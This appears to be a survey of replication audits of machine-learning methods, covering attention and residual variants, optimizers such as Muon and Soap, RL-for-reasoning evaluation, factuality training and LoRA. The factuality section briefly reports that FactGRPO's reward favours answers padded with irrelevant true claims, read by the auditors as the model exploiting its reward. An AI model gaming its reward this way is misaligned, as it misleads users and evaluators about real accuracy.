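In a Transformer, attention lets each token collect information from earlier tokens. The model gives each of those tokens a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed a replacement that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. For a token with score x, the weight is

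max(eˣ − 1, 0) / Σ |eˣ − 1|

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead computed the ordinary softmax weights, subtracted 1/n from each (n is the number of tokens) and set negative results to zero. Four tokens with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 show the difference:

| Function | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
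| Softpick as published | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Softpick as audited | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The audited version drops the second token completely and gives the first much less weight, so its success is evidence for a new function that kept the old name.

The published Softpick roughly matched softmax in a model with 340 million weights but did worse in one with 1.8 billion. In the larger model, its training loss was 0.12 higher than softmax's and its accuracy was 2.5 to 6 points lower on every task. Zhao and colleagues describe the original tests as stopping at 340 million weights, but Zuhri and colleagues also trained the larger model. By the end of training, about 21% of its attention heads (the units that each compute their own set of attention weights) produced almost no output, compared with 9% in the smaller model. Zuhri and colleagues suspect that these inactive heads reduce the model's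 capacity. They had not tuned the settings for Softpick, so better settings might help.

### A small rise in loss and a large fall in accuracy

Sigmoid attention converts each score into a weight separately, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. In the 2026 audit, its validation loss was 2.4% higher than the baseline's (2.547 against 2.489), but its average accuracy was 32.2%, against the baseline's 48.3%. The worst result was on LAMBADA, where accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, which often requires finding one particular earlier word. Zhao and colleagues think sigmoid attention spreads its weights too widely to pick out a single word.

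The exact size of the overall drop is uncertain. The paper reports losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks, which together with LAMBADA would lower the average by at most about 11 points, not 16.

The percentage also makes the change in loss look smaller than it is. Sigmoid attention raised the loss by 0.058, while Softpick and QK-Norm lowered it by 0.008 and 0.012. Anyone ranking these methods by loss would have rejected sigmoid attention but badly underestimated how much it reduced accuracy. Attention residuals raised the loss by 0.328, more than five times as much, but reduced accuracy by only 6 points.

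*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian technology company Yandex, describes a similar problem when comparing training settings. Ranking models by their loss on held-out training documents agreed only 42% with ranking them by average task score. Agreement rose to 94% when Yandex measured loss on code instead. But Yandex had chosen that code partly because losses on it agreed with programming scores, so the 94% is probably optimistic.

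### The check at 3 billion weights

Zhao and colleagues also tried to train the baseline and 12 of the changes at 3 billion weights. Training broke down for HybridNorm, SSMax and hyper-connections. HybridNorm failed with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500, so the cause was probably not bad luck. Of the two improvements that had survived the Bonferroni correction, only Softpick trained successfully at this size.

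At 3 billion weights, the seven promising changes that finished training all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. All seven were compared with the same single baseline run, so these are not independent confirmations. Their average lead was 1.2 points, up from 0.5 at 1.2 billion weights. Either the gains grew with model size or the larger baseline had an unlucky run, and distinguishing the two would take more baseline runs.

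The ranking also changed. QK-Norm with GeGLU, which had been within noise at 1.2 billion weights, came first, and Softpick fell to sixth of the seven. Each method was run once, so these changes in rank could easily be due to chance.

### Does a fixed recipe handicap new methods?

Both audits tested every change with settings developed for ordinary Transformers, so only the baseline ran with settings chosen for it. Keeping the settings fixed shows whether a change helps when someone adds it to an existing system, but not how well it could work with its own settings.

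Narang and colleagues give two arguments for keeping the settings fixed. They think a useful change should work across a reasonable range of settings. They also argue that if the settings were the main problem, they should have happened to suit at least a few of the changes, yet very few helped. The first argument sets a reasonable standard for a general-purpose improvement. The second is weaker because the settings were not random. If they were already close to ideal for the baseline, they would suit most modified models less well.

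The researchers tested whether different settings would improve one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. With the standard settings, its loss early in training was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 other configurations, varying the number of repetitions, the learning-rate schedule, the model's width and some internal components. Only two did better than the standard settings. The best reached a loss of 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap but was still worse than the baseline.

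Settings accounted for much of the method's apparent failure, but 25 attempts at tuning were not enough to reverse it. The improvement came from slightly enlarging the model and cutting the repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed much of what makes the method distinctive. Results for one method cannot show how many of the others would have succeeded with tuning.

Zhao and colleagues object that tuning each method would bring back the unfairness their audit was meant to remove. Giving every method the same amount of tuning would avoid that but take more computation. Each of their 1.2-billion-weight runs took about 16 hours on eight chips, so running each of the 20 models once takes roughly 2,600 chip-hours. Trying five settings for each would take about 13,000.

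The training recipe matters most for the changes that failed at 3 billion weights. Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for both model sizes, whereas Zuhri and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.0003 to 0.0002 for their larger model. A lower rate might have stabilized HybridNorm. Zhao and colleagues accept that different settings could stabilize the methods that failed, and claim only that these methods do not train under the shared recipe.

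### Failed changes in very large models

Hyper-connections and attention residuals both replace the residual connection, the part of a Transformer that adds each layer's output to a running total and passes that total to the next layer. Both performed clearly worse than the baseline in the 2026 audit but have since appeared in some of the largest open models.

Hyper-connections keep several running totals and learn how to mix them. If X holds the totals and F is the layer, the update is

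new X = B·X + C·F(A·X)

where A combines the totals into the layer's input, B mixes the totals with one another, and C distributes the layer's output among them. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports a training loss 0.027 lower than the baseline's on a mixture of experts with about 7 billion weights, and a gain of 6 points on a science test called ARC-Challenge. Those models trained on 500 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as in the audit.

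Zhao and colleagues tested a much simpler version of hyper-connections, with two totals and without the learned mixing at the layer's input, because their shared code could not support it. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the original method. They suggest that hyper-connections may help only in very large models, and attribute the original gains to a model with 671 billion weights. But *Hyper-Connections* reported gains at around 7 billion weights, so the simplified code or the shorter training is a more convincing explanation.

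*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes frequent instability when many layers use the original hyper-connections. If B enlarges the totals by just 5% at each layer, they grow almost nineteenfold over 60 layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), also from DeepSeek, restricts B to prevent this. The DeepSeek-V4 models, which have 284 billion and 1.6 trillion weights, use a version in which B has no negative entries and each row and column sums to one, so the mixing step can't amplify the totals. The unrestricted design may therefore deserve its poor reputation for stability, even though a restricted version was good enough for DeepSeek to adopt.

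Attention residuals replace the running sum of earlier layers' outputs with a weighted average. Each layer learns a vector w, gives each earlier output v the score w · RMSNorm(v), and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. The method lowered accuracy by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 3 billion.

Zhao and colleagues report that their code matches the original line by line, but two later papers describe the method differently. The audit divided the scores by the square root of the model's width, a step missing from the formula in *Depth Memory* (2026). In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this division makes every score about 45 times smaller, which pushes the average toward equal weights unless training enlarges w to compensate. The audit also started w at small random values, whereas *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes it as starting at zero.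 Nobody has shown that either difference caused the poor result.

Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed the method, tested it at a much larger scale. According to Raschka, in *Attention Residuals*, Moonshot trained two models with 48 billion weights on about 1.4 trillion tokens each, one with ordinary residual connections and one with attention residuals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Moonshot reported gains. Moonshot later built Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on attention residuals and a new form of attention, according to its announcement (Kimi, 2026).

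Kimi K3's performance is weak evidence for attention residuals in particular. Moonshot estimates that the model's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* notes that the company credits several changes together, including better data.

Yandex's results are more informative because Yandex tested the method separately and did not invent it. In models with 5 to 15 billion weights, a version that groups layers into blocks lowered the loss by about 0.017. It also raised scores by about 3 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and by 4.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Yandex then adopted it in a model with 80 billion weights.

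These experiments differ from the 2026 audit in model size, model type, optimizer and amount of training, so they do not explain why the audit got the opposite result. They do show that at least one of its six nominal failures, and probably two, can work in some form. The audits' failure rates therefore measure how often a change fails when a team rebuilds it once and runs it with someone else's settings, and they probably overstate how many of the ideas are worthless.

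## How much faster are new optimizers than a well-tuned AdamW?

Audits generally find that the best new optimizers are faster than a well-tuned AdamW, but usually by less than the factor of two that many inventors reported. Researchers usually tune each optimizer separately in these audits, unlike in the two audits of Transformer modifications. Researchers disagree about which optimizer is best and about whether its advantage shrinks as models grow.

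### How matrix-based optimizers differ from AdamW

AdamW updates each weight separately. It divides the running average of a weight's gradients by their typical size, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far per step as a weight with large ones. But most of a Transformer's weights are in matrices, and AdamW ignores how the entries of a matrix work together.

Muon was developed in a contest to train a small language model quickly. It updates a whole matrix at once. A matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value, and Muon gives all the patterns in an update roughly the same strength.

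A gradient matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) combines a pattern of strength 9, in which all four entries rise together, with a pattern of strength 1, in which the diagonal entries rise and the other two fall. AdamW's first update would have rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which changes all four weights equally and omits the weaker pattern. Muon's ideal update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and contains both patterns at equal strength.

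Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result. It scales the matrix X down and then repeats this step several times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Akhtar and colleagues used five passes, which make the singular values only roughly equal. Each pass replaces a singular value σ with aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A singular value of 0.1, for example, becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71.

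Soap, another matrix-based optimizer, tracks correlations among the gradient's rows and among its columns. It rotates the gradient to remove nearly all of these correlations, applies AdamW's calculation, and rotates the result back. Soap needs much more memory than AdamW, according to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Muon needs less memory than AdamW because it does not store the average of the squared gradients. It updates only the matrices inside the layers and is paired with AdamW for the remaining weights, such as the word embeddings.

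### What the inventors claimed

Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers with published claims of speedups over AdamW. Eight of the claimed speedups are 2×, DION's is 3× and Soap's is 1.4×.

Earlier audits had already raised doubts. As Wen and colleagues summarize them, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig found in 2021 that the best optimizer depends on the task and that unequal tuning can explain most of a claimed speedup. Kaddour and colleagues reported in 2023 that a well-tuned AdamW remained competitive on models similar to BERT and T5, two older language models. However, in the 2025 results of AlgoPerf, the benchmark that times optimizers on several tasks, matrix-based optimizers beat AdamW, as did methods that use Nesterov momentum, a small change that adds a slight look-ahead to each update.

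### Ten alternatives under one protocol

Wen and colleagues published their audit in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 0.13, 0.3, 0.52 and 1.2 billion weights. Each model trained on one, two, four or eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, which is about 20 tokens per weight. The tuning had three phases:

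1. For six combinations of model size and data, they varied one setting at a time over a grid and kept any new value that lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped. In one AdamW example, a longer warmup (the opening phase, in which the learning rate rises) cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch cut it to 3.263.
2. They identified the settings whose best value shifts with model size or data, and retuned only those for six more combinations. AdamW had four such settings. Muon had one, the learning rate.
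3. They fitted a formula to the best values from the 12 combinations and used it to choose settings for the model with 1.2 billion weights.

They calculated speedups like compute-equivalent gains, but in tokens. They fitted a curve to AdamW's final losses and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each optimizer's loss.

Their audit covers five of the ten claims:

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup in the audit |
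|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | None of significance below 0.5 billion weights |
| MARS | 2× | Under 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average |
| Muon | 2× | 1.3× to 1.4× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion weights |
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.3× to 1.4× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion weights |

Four of the five optimizers are faster than a well-tuned AdamW, but only Soap comes close to its published speedup, and only on small models. Soap is also one of the few whose inventors had tuned AdamW separately.

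Weak baselines explain much of the difference. The widely copied AdamW recipe came from GPT-3 and used a learning rate of 0.0006. A better learning rate made it up to twice as fast, and in the tuning example above, AdamW did best at 0.008. Using the same settings for every optimizer does not solve the problem either, because the best settings can differ. Lion, an optimizer that uses less memory than AdamW, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1.

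The Sophia paper tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its experiments used code that did not fully shuffle the training data. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with shuffled data. Tuning both optimizers equally could not remove this disadvantage, because it came from the data loader.

At 1.2 billion weights, AdamW with Nesterov momentum, a much simpler change, was about as fast as Muon and Soap, so their matrix calculations no longer offered a clear advantage. After training on 193 billion tokens, the Muon model had a lower loss than the AdamW model but averaged 66.98% on ten tasks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

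The speedups of the matrix-based methods shrank with larger models but grew with more data. At about eight times the compute-optimal amount of data, Soap or Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, replaced Muon as the best optimizer.

### A second careful audit ranks them differently

In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) published a similarly ambitious audit, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. At the largest size, AdEMAMix came first and MARS second, both well ahead of Muon and Soap. AdamW overtook Soap in longer runs.

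Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so their audit does not contradict its first place. AlgoPerf's 2026 results do not support that ranking, however, because AdEMAMix did badly there when it actually used its slow-moving average. The two audits do disagree about MARS, which reduces the noise in the gradients. It beat Muon and Soap in one audit and lost to them in the other.

Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to batch size, the number of tokens the model processes before each update. Batch size clearly affects the ranking, but their explanation has the direction wrong for MARS. Small batches give noisy gradients, which should favor a method that reduces noise, as MARS does. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. But MARS did badly in the smallest batches that Semenov and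 colleagues tried and improved as the batches grew, taking second place at a million tokens.

Differences in tuning fit the results better. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 for their 720-million-weight models, while Wen and colleagues found that 0.004 to 0.008 generally worked best for models with 520 million weights. When Semenov and colleagues swept the learning rate on a smaller model, Soap and Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value tested, so they might have done better at a higher one. MARS performed almost equally well at every value. A range that stops too low would therefore hurt Soap and Muon but hardly affect MARS.

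Other training settings mattered just as much. The original Muon applies no weight decay to the matrices it updates, and adding it greatly improved results at all three model sizes that Semenov and colleagues tested. They also compared Soap and AdamW on a model with 583 million parameters, and the winner changed when they switched from a popular codebase's settings to their own.

Both teams put substantial resources into tuning every method, yet MARS would count as a success in one audit and a disappointment in the other. A ranking of optimizers therefore applies mainly to the batch sizes and learning rates used to produce it. Results for the weak methods were more consistent. In both audits, Lion fell further behind AdamW as models grew, and Sophia gave no lasting gain.

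### Does the advantage keep shrinking?

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, challenged the conclusion that the gain fades. They trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, using the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues. They tuned each optimizer on the smallest model, then adjusted its settings by rule for the larger ones. They scaled the learning rate with μP, a scheme that keeps each update's effect on a layer's output roughly constant as the model gets wider, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width.

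With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size, but the advantage disappeared quickly with fixed settings. At 1.4 billion weights, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW when it used a scaling rule that works well for AdamW.

Small tuning errors have large effects because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change in compute of about 0.02/0.05, or 40%.

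Two details of the earlier audit make this explanation plausible. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings against a full sweep at 1.2 billion weights only for AdamW, where the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. They also stopped retuning Muon's weight decay after the first phase, because one value had worked well enough on all the small models. Qiu and colleagues found that keeping weight decay constant happens to suit AdamW but can be far from ideal for Muon. Muon may therefore have become steadily worse tuned as the models grew.

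The original team has since reached a similar diagnosis. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again found that ordinary Muon was only about 10% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. In many layers, multiplying a whole matrix by a constant leaves the model's output unchanged, so only the matrix's direction matters. Weight decay then works mainly by controlling the matrix's overall size, which determines how far each update turns it. Their method, Hyperball, fixes that size directly:

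new W = R · N(W − η · R · N(u))

Here W is the matrix, u is the update that Muon or AdamW proposes, R is the matrix's size at the start of training, and N scales a matrix to size one. With Hyperball, Muon was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion weights, and the gap grew with longer training. This evidence comes from Hyperball's inventors, so it deserves the same caution as other claims people make about their own methods. Their largest test, at 8 billion weights, gave a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand.

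The prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion weights also looks fragile. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, show that fitting a separate curve to each optimizer's results is unstable. The curve has the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. When they left out one run at a time and refitted AdamW's curve, A came out as 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. Many combinations of the constants fit small models equally well but can diverge for larger ones.

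Volkova and colleagues instead used AdamW's constants for every optimizer and gave each optimizer one factor that multiplies N and another that multiplies D. This more than halved the error in predicting results at 1.5 billion weights from smaller models. The factor on D was 1.41 for Muon and 1.75 for Soap with one family of models and training data, and 2.08 and 2.57 with another. A speedup near 2× may therefore be real in some settings. But the formula keeps each factor the same at every size, so it cannot show whether the gain shrinks at larger sizes.

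| Study | Largest model | Muon's advantage over AdamW | Trend with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 1.2 billion | 1.1× in tokens | Shrinks from up to 1.4× |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | About 1.4× in compute, leaving out the optimizer's own calculations | Steady |
| Volkova and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Data factor of 1.41 or 2.08 | Assumed constant |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.2 billion (main test) | 1.1×, or 1.2× to 1.3× with Hyperball | No fitted trend |

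Longer training does not seem to reduce the gain either. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon for most of the training lengths tested. Together, these results suggest that much of the shrinkage came from poorly scaled settings, and that a well-tuned Muon keeps a moderate advantage up to at least 1.4 billion weights. They do not show how large that advantage is in models a hundred times bigger.

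### Fewer tokens, but not always fewer hours

Most of these speedups count tokens and leave out the time that the optimizer itself takes. A simple estimate shows when that matters. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, each of Muon's passes takes about 6n³ operations. Ordinary training takes about 6n² operations per token for the same matrix, or 6n²B for a batch of B tokens. With k passes per update, Muon therefore adds a fraction of roughly

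k · n / B

to the calculation. In the larger language model that Akhtar and colleagues tested, n was 384, B was 4,096 and k was 5, which gives 47%. The real overhead was higher still, and the optimizer took 56% of the training time, compared with 9% for AdamW. In NVIDIA's 8-billion-weight model, n was 4,096, B was about 25 million and k was 16, which gives less than 0.3%. The estimate leaves out communication between chips, and the share is higher in a mixture of experts, where each expert processes only a small part of the batch.

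Even on large models, an optimizer that needs fewer steps than AdamW can take more time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. When Volkova and colleagues measured hours instead of tokens on the model family where Muon had done best, Muon's factor fell from 2.08 to 1.01. In the new fit, Muon also had a benefit equivalent to a 22% larger model, so it kept some advantage. Soap's factor, measured in hours, was 1.44.

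Muon may also need more tuning. In experiments by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon's average loss was 13.66% higher with one of the 23 settings picked at random than with its best setting, almost twice the gap for AdamW. With five random tries, Muon's gap fell to 1.69%, about four times AdamW's gap with the same number of tries.

### Muon in very large models

In 2025, Wen and colleagues could name only one notable large model whose developers had replaced AdamW, the trillion-weight Kimi K2. Moonshot pretrained it with MuonClip, a variant of Muon, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Several other developers have since used Muon. DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4 and credits it with faster and more stable training. Arcee used it for a model with 400 billion weights, described in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, which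 has 2.8 trillion weights, as Xin (2026) notes in *Tune the Baseline First*.

Companies rarely train a model of this size twice, so these decisions show that Muon works at that scale but not how much it saves. In the NVIDIA experiments, Khona and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion weights on as many as 3 trillion tokens, and both Muon and Soap reached a lower loss than AdamW. This makes it unlikely that the advantage vanishes at 7 billion weights, although the researchers do not calculate a speedup from it.

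Their comparison was not fully tuned. They scaled Muon's updates to the same typical size as AdamW's so that both could use the same learning rate, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect as models get wider. The task scores were mixed. On a 30-billion-weight model with equal batch sizes, Muon led by 58.2 to 54.5 on MMLU-Pro and by 82.5 to 79.7 on math, but tied on coding. On the 72-billion-weight model, Muon led by 63.5 to 59.0 on coding but trailed by 80.8 to 84.0 on math. For that larger model, the Muon run also used batches twice as large and gradually increased the batch size, so the optimizer was not the only difference.

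Muon's tolerance of large batches may matter more to a big laboratory than the tokens it saves. At 25 million tokens per batch, training on a trillion tokens takes 40,000 sequential updates. Doubling the batch size halves that number and lets more chips work in parallel. Khona and colleagues found that Muon and Soap still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW became less stable and less efficient.

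Soap needed fixes before it could train a model with 8 billion weights. The public code updated its rotation only about every ten steps, and each update left out the newest gradient. With this code, training oscillated and then recovered at 621 million weights, but broke down at 8 billion. Updating the rotation at every step, with the newest gradient included, solved the problem. Anyone who had tried only the public version on the larger model would have recorded Soap as a failure.

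As more developers adopt Muon, it is becoming a baseline, and a poorly tuned Muon can now exaggerate the gains of optimizers compared with it too. Xin re-tested a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. With shared settings, the variant was 1.52 times as efficient as ordinary Muon. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both, that fell to 1.03 times. These models had only 1.9 million active weights. In a simpler sweep that went up to 15 million, the tuned gain grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error), but the larger models had only one seed per setting. Using settings predicted from the smaller models, instead of tuning at the largest size, raised the error by 0.0014 for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for the variant, a sizable fraction of the gain.

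## How do claims fare in reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other fields?

Published gains outside pretraining also shrink or disappear. Researchers who re-tested reinforcement learning and fine-tuning methods often found that the original comparison had used an inaccurate score for the starting model or an untuned learning rate. Auditors in other fields have mostly counted unfair comparisons, which are easier to count than methods that don't work.

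### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers try to improve a model's reasoning by applying reinforcement learning to math or programming problems whose answers a program can check. The baseline is usually the same model before this training, and its score depends heavily on how it is tested. A model can lose points because the prompt has an unfamiliar format, a length limit cuts off its answer, or the checking program marks a correct answer wrong. If training mainly teaches the model to avoid these problems, its score rises even though its reasoning is no better.

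*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven papers that had drawn wide attention on social media. Most of them reported a score for the starting model well below the one in its official release or in a standardized evaluation. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model. One paper reported that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 math test by 21.4 points, from about 49%. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.3% for the same model before this training, which would reduce the gain to about 6 points.

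Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without re-running the trained models, and a better test might have raised the later scores too. The methods in the seven papers may therefore help, but most of the papers did not establish by how much.

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-ran trained models. Many of the claims rest on AIME 2024, a math competition with only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Models sample their answers randomly, and one unchanged model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten evaluations. Running another model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

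They then tested ten models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill, a family of small models already trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. They concluded that only one, DeepScaleR, clearly improved across several tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later re-tested some of the same models, averaging scores over 32 attempts at each question.

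| AIME 2024 score (%) | Published | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

The starting model scored 28.7% in the first re-test. Open-RS3's published score is 18 points higher, but in both re-tests it scored within about 2 points of 28.7%.

One success in ten is probably too low a count. FastCuRL, another of the ten, scored 36.3% on AIME 2024 and 27.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7% and 22.3% for the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that its gain did not carry over significantly to the 2025 questions. A t-test on their own means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.002 for 2024 and p ≈ 0.03 for 2025, before any correction for multiple tests. Two of the nine models counted as failures had been trained mainly to give shorter answers. However,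 repeating the evaluation reduces only the noise from sampling answers, not the uncertainty from having just 30 questions per exam and one training run per model.

Reinforcement learning did better when it started from models without the earlier imitation training. On MATH-500, Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%, although Qwen's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, held up best. OpenThinker raised another 7-billion-weight model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Its training solutions came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, an advantage that a model learning from its own attempts lacks.

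In 14 comparisons by Tu and colleagues, the published score was above the standardized one eight times and below it six times. The bias was clearer on AIME 2024, where six of seven published scores were above the standardized ones and the average excess was 5.2 points. Part of the gap arises because some of the original papers used different scoring rules. Tu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works on problems with checkable answers but that papers often overstate the gains.

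Some of the tests may also measure memorization. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem, it still answered 58% of MATH-500 problems correctly, but none from AIME 2025, a newer exam. The model had probably seen many of the older problems in training, which could help explain why random rewards improved Qwen models but often failed with Llama and OLMo models. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes such conflicting results to how well the model already suits the task. The benchmarks may also be too easy to fit. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) reports that training on a benchmark's practice questions gives nearly the same score as training on its test questions, so a higher score is poor evidence of further progress.

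### Methods meant to make models more factual

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, October 2026) reported the first independent reproduction of five methods for reducing false statements. The researchers rebuilt each method in its original setup, and none fully matched its published results.

| Method | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Factuality score 47.9, win rate for helpfulness 51.2% | 54.2 and 37.7% |
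| FactAlign | Gain of 24.8 points | Loss of 2.6 points after retraining |
| KnowRL | Short-answer score rises from 1.9 to 4.6 | Rises from 2.0 to 5.7 |
| FactGRPO | Both precision and detail improve | Precision rises by 1.1 and 2.8 points on two tests, detail falls |
| FAITH | Average gain of 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

KnowRL's score reproduces, but the scoring rule excludes questions the model declines to answer, and the released model declines most questions. The score can therefore rise without the model answering more questions correctly. FactAlign's released model beat its baseline by 2.7 points. The retrained version lacked part of the original training data, and that missing data may explain the released model's gain.

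Amatya and colleagues also used all five methods to train the same 8-billion-weight model. None significantly improved accuracy on either of two short-answer tests. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the original model answered 41.6% correctly. Three methods stayed within two points of that, while FactGRPO fell to 23.1% and FAITH to 17.0%. Only two gains on long answers were significant. FAITH had higher precision after the team filtered out irrelevant claims, but only because it answered in a single short sentence, and FactGRPO improved a combined score by 0.017 on one test.

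The test could have missed a small improvement. FactGRPO's reinforcement learning stage turned 38 of 817 TruthfulQA answers from wrong to right and 42 from right to wrong. With about 80 changed answers, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √80/817, or 1.1 percentage points, so a measured gain must exceed about two points to be significant.

The reward formulas suggest why larger gains did not appear. The main term in FactGRPO's reward is

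S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that evidence supports. An answer with 5 supported claims out of 10 earns 0.45, while one with 20 out of 40 earns 0.49, so the formula slightly favors longer answers that are no more accurate. It also gives full credit for true statements that have nothing to do with the question. Amatya and colleagues found such padding in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and regard it as evidence that the model exploited the reward. But the share for the methods that answered at length ranged from 36% to 46%, so FactGRPO's training did not visibly make the padding worse.

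Limits in the reproduction also weaken the case against FactGRPO. The team used only a tenth of the published amount of training, trained each method only once, and had to replace code, data or scoring models that the original developers had not released.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

LoRA is the most common way to fine-tune a language model without adjusting all its weights. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that an input x produces the output

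Wx + BAx

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns contains 16.8 million numbers. The thin matrices A and B together contain only 65,536 at rank 8, where the rank sets how thin they are. Researchers have proposed many variants and reported large improvements, such as about 10% on school math problems for PiSSA, which starts A and B from the strongest patterns in W.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 of them used a fixed learning rate. They then tuned the learning rate separately for plain LoRA and nine variants. On a model with 0.6 billion weights, the best results of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of one another. Their results for a model with 1 billion weights show how a fixed learning rate can create a gain or reverse it:

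| Learning rate | LoRA's math accuracy (%) | PiSSA's math accuracy (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Best for each method | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

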